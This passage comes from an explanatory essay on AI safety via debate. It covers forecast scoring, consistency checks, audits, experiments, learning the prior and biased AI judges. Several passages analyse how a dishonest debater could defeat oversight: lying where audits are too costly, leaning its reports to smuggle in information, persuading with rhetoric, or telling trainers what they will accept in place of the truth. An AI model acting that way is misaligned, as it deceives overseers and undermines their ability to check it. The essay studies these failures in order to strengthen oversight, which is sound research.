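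Suppose every copy believes that the chance of a 30% fall is 0.9, when it is 0.7. Under reciprocal scoring with a squared penalty, a copy that says 0.9 loses nothing, and one that discovers the truth and says 0.7 loses 0.04. Scoring against real outcomes would instead favour the second copy by 0.04 on average. In the market, the first copy to raise the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.37 if the others agree, but it would lose 0.07 on average if real outcomes determined its reward. The market does protect against empty agreement, because forecasters who all repeat one number never improve on each other and so earn nothing, but it doesn't protect against an error they sincerely share.

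Srinivasan and colleagues say empirical tests are the most important remaining work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) casts doubt on the simpler idea of settling an ordinary prediction market at its own closing price. Researchers once settled a market this way when the scientific replications it covered took too long, and the market turned out to be right about 75% of the results. But the traders had believed they would be paid according to the real results. If they had known otherwise, they might have bet on each other's opinions, as investors do in a bubble.

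### Looking for contradictions

A judge who can't check a forecast may still be able to check whether it is consistent with the debater's other forecasts. Bob could cross-examine an earlier copy of Alice. Suppose the copy gives a 60% chance that dengue cases will fall by at least 30% and, when Bob rephrases the question, a 50% chance that they won't. The judge only needs to add the two numbers to see that something is wrong, because they total 110% instead of 100%. Someone who could sell Alice two bets at those prices, one on each outcome and each paying $1 if it wins, would collect $1.10 and pay out exactly $1 whatever happened.

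*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns this idea into a measure. It treats a model's probabilities as prices in a market with a logarithmic scoring rule and calculates the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by exploiting them. A set of forecasts fails if that profit is at least 0.01. For an event and its opposite, with forecasts *a* and *b*, the guaranteed profit works out as

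−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Alice's forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.0102, so she narrowly fails. Forecasts of 0.99 and 0.11 also add up to 1.1, but they give 0.057, because this measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1. Other contradictions are just as easy to spot. Cases can't be more likely to fall by at least 30% than by at least 20%, and the chance that the city vaccinates and cases then fall can't exceed the chance that it vaccinates.

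Checking forecasts for contradictions doesn't require knowing the outcome, so it can be done even for forecasts about the next century. It also suits debate, because a judge with little skill can confirm a contradiction even if finding it took a clever opponent. A contradiction shows that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but not which one.

Passing these coherence checks proves much less than failing them. Suppose the true chance of a 30% fall is 0.3. Alice gives a probability of 0.99 that the fall will happen and 0.01 that it won't. Her forecasts are coherent, but her expected Brier loss on the fall is 0.69. Bob gives 0.33 and 0.72, which add up to 105%, but his expected loss on the fall is 0.21. A judge who went by coherence alone would reward Alice, even though her forecast is far worse. Training on coherence alone has the same weakness, because a model can satisfy it by holding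 a consistent set of false beliefs, or by answering 50% to every question and its opposite.

### Trusting a track record

Debaters can also earn trust on questions that resolve within weeks, such as next month's dengue cases, and the judge can then rely on them for questions that take years. One question is too few to show who forecasts better. When the true chance is 0.7, Bob's forecast of 0.5 scores better than Alice's 0.8 in three cases out of ten, even though hers is closer to the true chance. Over 100 independent questions with the same numbers, Alice would have the better total about 84% of the time. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter article by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, estimates that telling consistent skill from luck takes on the order of 100 questions. People in that project needed nine months to build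 such a record, whereas an AI model can answer 100 questions in an afternoon and has its record as soon as they resolve.

The evidence on how good that record would be is mixed and somewhat old. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) cites studies in which language models approached or exceeded human accuracy, but also 2025 tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which expert forecasters still beat AI systems by a significant margin. Developers have released much stronger models since then, and Schneider and Schramm think a model's general capability probably matters more for its forecasts than the procedure around it. The experts' lead has therefore probably narrowed and may have disappeared by late 2026.

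Their own experiment tested whether AI forecasters improve by reading each other's arguments. They used 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, all of which had since resolved. The forecasters were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, whose training data ended before the questions appeared. Three forecasters first answered each question separately. Each then read the forecasts and reasoning of all three and could revise its answer. The group's forecast was the median. Some groups contained one copy of each model, and others contained three copies of the same model. In some groups every member had the same background information, and in others each had a different part of it.

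The measure was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.693.

| Group | Information | Before deliberation | After deliberation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
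| Three copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Groups of different models improved by about 4%, and groups of copies of one model did not improve. The gain is statistically fragile because Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for testing four kinds of group, and a common correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The extra information did not significantly change accuracy even before deliberation, so the experiment could not show whether models benefit from pooling what they know.

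The models were also cooperating, with no reward for winning and no judge to choose between them. Still, the result for copies is a concern for debate, which usually trains a model against itself. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies may share the same biases, so that another copy's forecast adds no independent view. A debater with the same biases would also be slow to challenge a forecast that those biases favor. Pairing models from different developers might help, though the 2018 proposal preferred copies because they are equally strong.

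### Plausible months and an implausible two years

Even an excellent record on monthly questions does not guarantee an accurate two-year forecast. Alice could try to address this by predicting how cases will change each month, so that the judge only has to check one month. Irving and colleagues show that this works if every step follows from the last by a fixed rule. The debaters repeatedly halve the 24 months, as they halved the range when counting primes, until they disagree about a single month.

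The method breaks down when chance is involved, as it is in real epidemics. Suppose cases are equally likely to fall or rise by 3% each month. Alice describes a future in which they fall in 18 months and rise in 6, which leaves them 31% lower. Whichever month Bob picks, the judge sees a change that had an even chance of happening, so Alice can choose the outcome of every month without making an implausible claim about any of them. Yet the chance of 18 or more falling months out of 24 is only about 1.1%.

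Bob could point out that 18 falls out of 24 is suspicious. Irving and colleagues suggest this kind of reply, where the honest debater finds some quantity that changes in an implausible way, but they doubt that one always exists. In a real epidemic, the luck could be spread over rainfall, travel and mosquito numbers, so no simple total would reveal it. Bob could instead describe another plausible future in which cases rise. That would show that single examples can't decide the question, but a dishonest Bob could use the same reply against a typical example. Fixing all the random events in advance would restore the original method in theory. However, Irving and colleagues expect that real systems could not learn to play that game, especially when small changes have large effects, and they leave the problem open.

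In a case as simple as this one, the debaters could argue about the probability itself instead of an example. If Alice claims that a 30% fall has a 50% chance, she has to give the chance if cases fell in the first month and the chance if they rose. With even odds, the two numbers must average 50%. Since her claim is too high, at least one of them is too high, and Bob can challenge that one by asking her to split it the same way for the second month. After at most 24 rounds, they have specified whether cases rose or fell in every month, and the judge can work out where cases end up.

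That only works if both debaters accept the monthly odds, which are themselves forecasts. If the true chance of a fall each month is 60% rather than 50%, the chance of at least 18 falls in two years rises from 1.1% to 9.6%. A forecaster who said 50% every month would have a Brier score only 0.01 worse per question than one who said 60%, but would underestimate the two-year chance by a factor of more than eight.

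## What if only an experiment or long experience could settle the claim?

Barnes and colleagues tried a physics debate question about a counterintuitive behaviour of slinkies, the coiled toy springs. Videos show clearly what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation for it. The team dropped the question because they wanted debaters to answer from an understanding of the problem. They wrote that they did not expect debate to work if a debater could only say, "I don't know why this is the case but I have empirical evidence."

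A judge can still settle the slinky question by watching the video, though the judge then learns little from the debate except which video to watch. The one-dose claim is harder because nobody has run the trial yet, but a trial can settle it if somebody pays for one. An AI system may also know something only because it has seen millions of examples, far more than a judge has time to look at, and that problem needs a different remedy.

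### Experiments as moves in a debate

Bob could challenge Alice's one-dose claim by asking for the trial instead of arguing about what it would show. The debate would then need a rule for who chooses the test. If Alice chooses, she can pick a test that she would pass even if her claim were false. For example, she might propose measuring antibodies a month after the injection, before any difference between one dose and two has had time to appear. If Bob can choose any test, he can demand a trial so large that nobody will pay for it, then point out that Alice's claim is untested.

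One compromise is to let Bob choose any test within a fixed budget and make Alice say beforehand which result would refute her. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) uses a similar commitment for an AI agent that has to work out an unknown mechanism. Each rival explanation comes with a next step and a predicted result, worded so that a different result counts against the explanation.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) also requires a critic who calls an answer wrong to supply a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test. The criticism counts only if a verifier can confirm the witness within a set budget. A critic may also object that an answer leaves out too much for anyone to check it within the budget. Under such rules Bob can't win by bluffing, but Alice may lose with a true claim because testing it would exceed the budget.

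Neither debater should run the test. If Alice could invent the results, "the trial found no difference" would be as hard to judge as her original claim, because the judge would have only her word for it. Irving and colleagues let debaters choose which parts of a large question to reveal, as long as they cannot fake them, and the same rule should apply to experiments.

When an experiment is done on a computer, a separate program can run it and keep the log. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) suggests checking a hash of the output when a run should give the same result every time. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Runs that involve chance need to be repeated with different random seeds, with an agreed range for the results. A trial on children can't be checked this way, so the judge would have to trust the people who ran it.

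A genuine record may still be irrelevant to the claim. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that checks research papers by running their code. It accepts a result as evidence only if the result comes from the dataset, measure and model that the claim is about. The system tested one paper's claim that a program for generating 3D city scenes followed written instructions, running the program once with the instruction "university campus" and once with "industrial district". After the system repaired some faults in the software set-up, both runs produced output. However, the program had passed the same description to its drawing component each time, so the runs did not support the claim. A simpler AI reviewer, which read the paper and the code's documentation but ran nothing, had marked the claim as supported.

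### How often does somebody have to run the test?

A judge cannot afford to test every claim, but random audits can make lying unprofitable even if most claims go untested. Suppose that, compared with telling the truth, a debater gains *g* from a lie that nobody checks and loses *L* from a lie that a test exposes. If the judge orders a test with probability *q*, a lie is worth on average

(1 − q) · g − q · L

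The expected payoff from a lie is negative once the audit rate *q* exceeds g/(g + L). With *g* = 1 and *L* = 9, the threshold is 10%. At an audit rate of 11%, the debater loses an average of 0.1 per lie.

The penalty for a caught lie has to be larger than the loss from an ordinary defeat. If it only equals what the lie would have gained, *L* equals *g* and the judge has to test half of all claims. The judge must also decide at random whether to test a claim, and do so after the debater has committed to it. Otherwise the debater could save its lies for claims that won't be tested.

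The calculation assumes the test is decisive, which real trials rarely are. No trial can show that one dose is exactly as good as two, so Alice and Bob would first have to agree on how large a difference matters. Suppose 1% of children who get two doses catch dengue in a season, compared with 2% of those who get one. A trial would need about 2,300 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. One in five such trials would miss the difference and fail to refute Alice's false claim. If one dose were as good, about one trial in forty would wrongly find it worse, and she would be punished for telling the truth.

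If a test exposes a lie with probability *s* and wrongly convicts an honest debater with probability *f*, the threshold becomes

g / (s · (g + L) − f · L)

With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.025, the judge has to test about 13% of claims instead of 10%. With a weaker test, the judge has to test even more. If the test convicts honest and dishonest debaters equally often, it gives them no reason to be honest, however many claims the judge tests.

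The gain from lying must also have a limit. The developer sets both *g* and *L* during training, but a system with its own aims might also gain from a lie in ways the developer doesn't control. If the lie were worth 1,000 to the system, the developer would have to test 99% of claims for a penalty of 9 to deter it.

People also have to be able to tolerate the lies that aren't caught. At an audit rate of 10%, a debater who always lies gets away with nine lies on average before the first test. Raising the penalty to 999 would lower the threshold to 0.1%, but at that rate the debater would get away with 999 lies on average, and training would rarely apply the penalty that is supposed to discourage lying.

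Cost is the main obstacle to testing the one-dose claim. If the trial cost $10 million, testing 13% of such claims would cost $1.3 million per claim, averaged over all claims, and each result would take at least one dengue season. Running code is far cheaper. Yue and colleagues report an average total cost of $14.40 for papers with at least one completed experiment, so auditing 13% of them would cost less than $2 per paper, averaged over all of them.

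If a developer never audits claims that are too expensive to test, a debater that can recognise those claims may lie about them and stay honest everywhere else. Finished medical trials with unpublished results might help, because the developer could check claims about them without running a new trial.

### What changes when critics can run code

*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of letting a critic run experiments. One copy of Claude 4 Sonnet, the generator, proposed a series of operations to clean up a messy table of data, and another copy criticised them. In some conditions the critic could run code on the table. The score below is the share of operations aimed at columns that exist. Claude 4 Sonnet is well behind the models of late 2026.

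| Set-up | Score | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0.814 | – |
| Generator checks its own work by running code | 0.801 | −1.3 (not significant) |
| Critic without code | 0.743 | −7.0 |
| Critic runs code | 0.817 | +0.3 |
| Critic runs code, and generator acts only on objections that cite evidence in the data | 0.867 | +5.3 |

The critic without code did harm because it raised problems that did not exist, and the generator accepted them. In a sample of transcripts, the generator accepted 95.3% of the critic's points, and about half of the operations it added in response had no basis in the data. Letting the critic run code removed the harm, but the generator improved significantly only when it also had to ignore objections that lacked evidence.

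Parmar and colleagues explain this with an inequality. Criticism helps if it rescues more wrong outputs than it destroys right ones:

(1 − p) · c · r > p · (1 − c)

Here *p* is the share of outputs that are initially right, *c* is the critic's accuracy, and *r* is the chance that the generator repairs an error the critic has found. If 80% of outputs are already right and half of the repairs succeed, the critic has to be right more than about 89% of the time to improve the results. A critic that can look up the answer in the data may be that accurate, but one that relies on its own impression may not be.

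These agents cooperated without a judge, and nobody trained them on the outcome, so the result does not show that experiments would keep a debater honest. The score is also crude, because an operation can target a real column and still do the wrong thing to it.

A counterexample can help a judge because it is easier to check than to find. Elasky and colleagues compared a judge who heard only the model defending its answer with one who also heard a critic. The critic could, for instance, point to an input on which a program failed. With three of five pairs of models, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points when the judge also heard the critic. Debate did not help with the other two pairs, where the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge in those pairs also tended to treat the critic's objection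 as testimony instead of checking it.

Often nobody can run the test. Of the 28 papers with code on which Yue and colleagues tested execution, 11 lacked some resource that the experiments needed and 9 had problems with the software environment. The system was allowed three rounds of repairs to things like file paths, but it could not change the experiment itself. After those repairs, it completed at least one experiment for 14 papers and obtained valid evidence for at least one claim in only 8. Running the code reduced errors slightly. The system wrongly marked 6.5% of flawed or doubtful claims as supported with the execution step, and 8.0% without it.

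Rerunning an experiment may not settle a claim, even when the new results clearly differ from the reported ones. The paper on city scenes reported an image-quality score of 369, where lower is better. Two new runs gave 392 and 390, and nothing in the settings explained the gap. The system marked the claim as questionable and left the decision to the human reviewer.

*From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a tool that turns the claims of research papers into tests a computer can run. The tool found no suitable test for 189 claims, many of which this kind of testing can't cover. If a claim fails its test, the tool treats the failure as a sign that it translated the claim badly, not as evidence against the claim. A losing debater could also blame the translation, which is another reason to specify in advance the test and the result that would settle the claim.

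These systems experiment on software and data. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) recommends that AI agents run checks designed to refute their own conclusions, and discusses POPPER, an earlier system that runs such checks on scientific hypotheses. POPPER's "experiments" are statistical analyses of existing data, and as of April 2026 nobody had connected it to physical ones. Such a system could compare the medical records of children who had one dose with those of children who had two, but because it could not assign the doses at random, it might mistake a difference between the families for an effect of the vaccine.

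### Knowledge spread over many examples

Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model that has learned to answer checkable questions will also report it correctly, and inaccessible otherwise. What a bank statement shows is easier to check than how much money is really there. People can check whether a machine breaks down tomorrow, but perhaps not whether one of its parts has hidden damage today. A model that predicts breakdowns well may have learned to track the damage without learning to report it.

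The same can happen with scientific intuition. Someone who senses that a piece of code will be hard to maintain may have no better justification than a long history of similar hunches that turned out right. Debate has trouble with such knowledge because it narrows the dispute to one small piece of evidence, which may be almost worthless alone.

Suppose Alice believes the one-dose claim because of 10,000 independent patient records, each of which multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.0005. Together they multiply the odds by about 148, so a judge who started at even odds should end up more than 99% confident. Bob says the records are irrelevant, so each one multiplies the odds by exactly 1. If they halve the set of records repeatedly until one is left, the judge has to decide whether that record multiplies the odds by 1.0005 or by 1. A person can't judge such a small difference, although the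 whole case depends on it.

Asking the model to report what it has learned is not enough. If people reward answers that are plausible and consistent, the model can answer the question "Which answer will the person training me accept?" instead of "Is this part damaged?" A capable model that does this will earn at least as much reward as one that reports honestly. Christiano suspects that this strategy may also be easier to learn, because honest reporting requires the model to translate its internal knowledge into words. For this reason, he doubted in 2020 that debate could be a complete solution.

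### Turning the data into beliefs people can read

Shortly afterwards, Christiano proposed an approach he called learning the prior, in which a machine searches through the data but people decide which conclusions are reasonable. In statistics, a prior is how plausible somebody finds a hypothesis before seeing the data. Barnes explains a simplified version of the approach in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*.

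Her example is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky happens to stand on snow. A neural network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of the picture mean "husky". That rule fits the labelled photographs perfectly well and fails on a husky standing on grass. People who have never heard of huskies would still find it more plausible that the word refers to a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The method uses this preference in the following steps:

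1. People rate how plausible they find various bodies of background belief, each called Z. For the dogs, Z is a set of instructions for recognising breeds. A model learns to imitate the ratings.
2. People look at labelled examples and say how likely each label would be if a given Z were true. A model learns to imitate these answers too.
3. A computer searches for the Z with the highest total score. The score is the logarithm of Z's plausibility plus, for every example in the data, the logarithm of the probability that people using Z would give to the correct label.
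4. As the search reaches new versions of Z, people rate some of those as well, and the models train on the new ratings.
5. People use the winning Z to answer some of the new questions, such as the photographs of dogs on grass. A further model learns to imitate their answers and handles the rest.

People never have to study the whole dataset. They judge one example at a time, and the computer adds up the results.

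For the vaccine debate, the data might be the dose requirements of twenty older vaccines. Suppose two rules fit them equally well, each giving every correct answer a probability of 0.9. The first rule is that vaccines made from weakened live virus need fewer doses, and people give it a plausibility of one in ten. The second is that vaccines first tested in rich countries need fewer doses, and people give it a plausibility of one in a thousand. The first rule scores ln(0.1) + 20 · ln(0.9) = −4.4 and the second −9.0, so the search selects the first. If the new vaccine was first tested in a rich country but contains no live virus, Alice can't use the second rule to support the one-dose claim.

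Human plausibility ratings give less protection against a bad rule as the data grow. Suppose there are 200 vaccines, and the rule about rich countries gives each correct answer a probability of 0.99 while the other rule stays at 0.9. The rule about rich countries then wins with a score of −8.9 to −23.4, although people still find it a hundred times less plausible. If the rule is sound, the evidence should outweigh people's doubts. But if it fits only because of some quirk in how companies tested those 200 vaccines, its low plausibility rating will no longer be enough to reject it.

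Debate can be used again when Z is too long for one person to read. The debaters then argue about what to conclude about the new vaccine if everything in Z is true. They can cite the few passages that matter, and the judge only has to decide what follows from those. The judge doesn't have to assess 10,000 tiny shifts in the odds, because the search has already accounted for them.

The main objection is the size of Z. A text that contains everything a large model has learned might run to trillions of words. Reading one trillion at 250 words a minute would take about 7,600 years without a break. Nobody could write it out in full, so Christiano suggests a second model that produces any part of it on request. The judge then sees only the parts the debaters cite, and has to trust that the rest does not contradict them.

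Finding a good Z is also difficult. Neural networks learn efficiently because we can calculate how to adjust each internal number to reduce the error, but we can't do this for a long text. Barnes suggests that people could propose hypotheses and a model could learn to imitate their proposals, which would help guide the search.

Some knowledge may not fit into words. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling photographs from written instructions, which would have to explain how to find edges and shapes pixel by pixel. She doubts that written instructions could convey what a model knows about protein folding. An alternative is to make Z a neural network with notes on what its parts do, so that a person could use a part that detects floppy ears without knowing how it works. But the notes may be false. If a note describes a snow detector as a husky detector, the network works just as well on the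 original photographs, and only a person who finds its structure suspicious would notice the error.

Even if this worked, the basic method would give only the answers of a person who had read Z, which might be worse than those of someone who had practised on the data for years. Christiano hoped to go further by replacing the individual human ratings with debate or a related method, but this makes the scheme depend on debate working well. Barnes calls imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* likewise says that much still needed working out.

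Barnes also notes that developers can train models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, if an experiment can supply the answers. She thinks such questions are unlikely to cover everything a model has learned from its data.

In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues concede that some truths may be knowable only through learned heuristics, especially in AI research. A good researcher may have reliable "research taste", a sense of which projects are worth pursuing, without being able to defend it step by step. Turning such knowledge into arguments might require very large argument trees, and training a debater to use them could be impractical. Buhl and colleagues leave open how many questions in AI research are like this.

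They expect the problem to reduce the range of questions that debate can answer, and they worry more about false claims with compelling arguments. That makes sense if the judge can decline to rule. But if the judge has to choose between two research plans, a debater with good taste may lose to one whose plan is worse but easier to defend, and training would then favour plans that are easy to defend.

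Random audits may be more practical here than for vaccines. In the setting Buhl and colleagues describe, an AI system works on a research question in an isolated datacentre for about twelve hours at a time. A developer could occasionally carry out both the losing and the winning plan and compare the results. This would reward good taste in projects that show results within days, but not in research directions whose value takes years to become clear.

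## Can a judge rule on quality, taste and the weight of evidence?

Research taste is one kind of fuzzy judgment. Another is the claim in the vaccine debate that three observational studies are strong enough to act on. The studies already exist and anyone can read them, but Alice and Bob may agree on every number and still disagree about how much the numbers prove.

Bowkis and colleagues count judgments about what research implies as both fuzzy and hard to supervise, because they lack clear criteria and people get them wrong in systematic ways. Spotting a bus in a picture is also fuzzy, but easy to supervise.

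A task that seems to have clear right answers can still involve fuzzy decisions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The code may run correctly, but the model being tested could learn from the filename that it is taking a test. Reviewers may miss this because a human researcher would probably not make the same mistake.

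Scientists often recover from bad judgments because later work exposes the errors, though this happens more easily in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. The city might recover too, if it vaccinates and then watches what happens. Bowkis and colleagues worry about decisions that allow no second attempt, such as releasing a powerful AI system because a flawed body of research made it look safe.

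### Splitting one judgment into several

Debate is supposed to make a hard judgment manageable by splitting it. The first objection that Bowkis and colleagues raise is that some of the parts will be fuzzy too. The claim about the three studies might split into these questions:

- Did a laboratory confirm the dengue cases?
- Were the vaccinated and unvaccinated children otherwise alike?
- Do the results carry over to a city with different mosquitoes?

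The first question is crisp. The second is partly crisp, because the records show the children's ages and family incomes, but someone must still judge whether unrecorded differences matter. The third is about as fuzzy as the original claim, so a debater with a weak case has an incentive to end the debate there.

Splitting a question can still help, as Bowkis and colleagues grant, but each part may have to be much easier to judge than the whole. Suppose a judge would get the whole question right 60% of the time and each of four parts right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The judge rules on only one part, but a dishonest debater who can predict the judge's errors will pick a part the judge gets wrong, if there is one. The judge gets all four parts right 66% of the time, so splitting is slightly better than asking the whole question. If the judge gets each part right only 85% of the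 time, that figure drops to 52%, and asking the whole question is better. Researchers can measure these rates using questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't.

### Three studies with the same flaw

The second objection is about recombining the parts of an argument. In a typical debate, the conclusion follows if all the supporting claims are true. But when evidence only makes a conclusion more likely, the judge has to weigh it, and its weight depends on how the pieces are related.

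Suppose the city starts at even odds that the vaccine works. Each study found a benefit, and each result is three times as likely if the vaccine works as if it doesn't (a likelihood ratio of 3). If the studies are independent, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. But perhaps the families who chose the vaccine were also more likely to have window screens, and none of the studies took this into account. In the extreme case, the second and third studies add no evidence to the first, and the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%. A city that wants to be 90% sure should act at 96% and wait at 75%.

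Alice has described each study correctly, so Bob can expose this problem only by challenging her assumption that the studies are independent. Whether they are independent is another fuzzy question.

Even a suspicion that studies share a flaw weakens their combined evidence. Suppose each of three studies finds a benefit 90% of the time if the vaccine works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. With a 10% chance that they share a flaw that makes them all come out the same way, the odds that the vaccine works fall from 27 to 1 to about 14 to 1. With a 50% chance, they fall to about 5 to 1, or 83%. This is closer to the 75% for a certain shared flaw than to the 96% for no shared flaw, because three matching results make a shared flaw more likely.

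Bowkis and colleagues expect more of these hidden links in AI safety research, because AI agents often share training data, methods and even the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Ten papers might all suggest that a new model is safe but rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues mention one technique, the Bayesian belief network, which is a diagram that records which pieces of evidence depend on which others. Alice would at least have to state her assumptions about independence, so Bob could attack them, but the judge could not tell from the diagram who was right.

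*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer with a protocol for fuzzy evidence that rejects arguments in which a few small errors could overturn the conclusion. In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do, but fewer than half actually do. She must then have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted in her favour. If Bob checks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a 25% chance of finding one she misdescribed. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error would change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him win by pointing out that one error would be enough.

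The chance of catching an error shrinks as the debate gets deeper. If each paper's support rests on another vote of this kind, and so on for three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false leaf. Repeating the debate about 290 times would then catch a false claim 99% of the time. With 99 subclaims at every step, checking every leaf would take nearly a million rulings. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking it questions.

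Their protocol would not help with the window screens, because it assumes that everybody has agreed in advance on how the parts combine. If the rule is that most of the three studies must support the vaccine, and Alice says that all three do, she can be wrong about the majority only if she has misdescribed at least two. One random check would then catch her with a probability of at least two thirds. But she has described all three correctly, so she wins, even though the rule is wrong because it ignores the link between the studies.

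### When a debater selects from the truth

An honest debater still has to choose which true facts to mention. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is with evidence that also suggests somebody neglected its maintenance. The judge then reaches the correct verdict, but also forms an opinion about the neglect, which nobody debated.

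Holland and colleagues study this in a mathematical model of debate in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and the opponent can challenge any of them. The opponent has to tolerate small differences, because both sides estimate the probabilities from samples. A debater can therefore lean each report slightly in one direction to convey other information. A small enough lean barely affects the debater's chance of winning. The amount conveyed grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the lean, until all of the information has been conveyed. A debater who halves the lean needs four times as many rounds to convey the same amount.

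In the vaccine debate, Alice might truthfully defend the three studies but take all her examples of careful work from the one that the vaccine's maker ran. The judge may end up trusting the maker, which could matter if a later debate ends on a claim about the maker's safety record. Bob has a reason to mention facts that weaken the studies, but he gains nothing by correcting an impression that doesn't affect who wins this debate.

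Presentation can also affect the verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which rhetorical techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, even though the evidence was the same.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a pattern across many rounds as well as a single report. Random errors tend to cancel out but a consistent lean does not, so a window of 100 rounds can reveal a lean about ten times smaller than a single round can. The remedy requires more checking from the judge, and it works only if each report has a correct probability to lean away from. It is much less clear what a neutral selection of facts about three studies would look like. Holland and colleagues measure how much information a debate reveals but do not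 test whether it changes what people believe.

### What "this poem is better" could mean

Suppose Alice and Bob debate which of two poems is better. Whether the judge can settle this depends on what "better" means.

The claim that one poem is better than another might mean that the judge likes it more. The judge is then the best authority on the answer, but a debate can still be useful by pointing out something the judge missed, such as an uneven rhythm that imitates a character's limp. The debate may also create the preference it is supposed to measure. A debater trained on these verdicts learns how to make this judge like a poem, which is a different skill from finding a poem the judge would like. Asking the judge again a week later would help show whether the debate created the preference.

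If "better" means that experts would prefer the poem, the claim is about other people's preferences, which a survey can check. The judge needs a good sense of what the experts would say, but doesn't need taste. A developer could use the city's audit method here too, by putting a random sample of such claims to real experts. The answer still depends on who runs the survey and how. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes *WritingPreferenceBench*, a 2025 test set that used 11 professional evaluators. They first trained for eight hours to apply a common scale from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair of texts stayed in only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same one and the scores differed by at least a point. These rules produce a clear consensus partly by leaving out the close calls, which two good debaters would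 be most likely to argue over.

Experts and ordinary readers can also want different things. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), an AI judge's novelty scores predicted the preferences of both groups, but its scores for pragmaticality (roughly, whether an expression makes sense in its context) matched only those of ordinary readers. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges of creative writing, notes that its labels reflect the consensus of the particular groups who supplied them.

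"Better" could also mean that people will still admire the poem in a hundred years. That is a forecast, and it would take too long to score. Lasting admiration is also an imperfect measure of quality, because schools and publishers influence which poems survive.

Some people would reject all three readings and say that a poem can be better even if nobody ever notices. On that view, a debate can still correct false descriptions of the poems, such as a claim that one follows a strict metre, but it has no leaf that would settle which poem is better. Some moral disagreements may be similar.

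Bowkis and colleagues class writing as a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise, because people can give a reliable training signal. This seems right for clear differences in quality, but it is less obvious when an AI model judges instead of people, as it would in most training debates.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, asked people and an AI judge to rate 100 stories by humans and 100 by AI models for creativity and ten related qualities, without telling them who wrote what. People gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, which is not a significant difference. The AI judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a perfect 5. It favoured the AI stories on all 11 qualities, while people did so significantly on only two. Among the human stories,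 its scores for surprise had almost no relationship to people's scores.

A judge like this is of little use for training because it can't distinguish AI stories by creativity. Its creativity scores also tracked its elaboration scores more closely than its scores for any other quality. If developers used it to judge a debate, Alice could probably win more often by adding detail.

Other AI judges have done better. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet closely matched two human raters on originality, fluency, flexibility and elaboration. GPT-4o matched them less well, and in one case its scores tended to rise as theirs fell. The two raters agreed closely with each other, which may have made them easier to match. These results are a reason to test a judge on the kind of writing it will score before relying on it.

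### Asking more judges

Taking the majority view of several judges works very well if their errors are independent. If their errors are correlated, adding judges helps less, just as adding studies helps less when they share the same flaw.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI models from seven model families on how two sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. To estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth, Kohli used the formula

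n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth no more than 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions in the main dataset, compared with 71.8% for its best member and a predicted 94% for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases.

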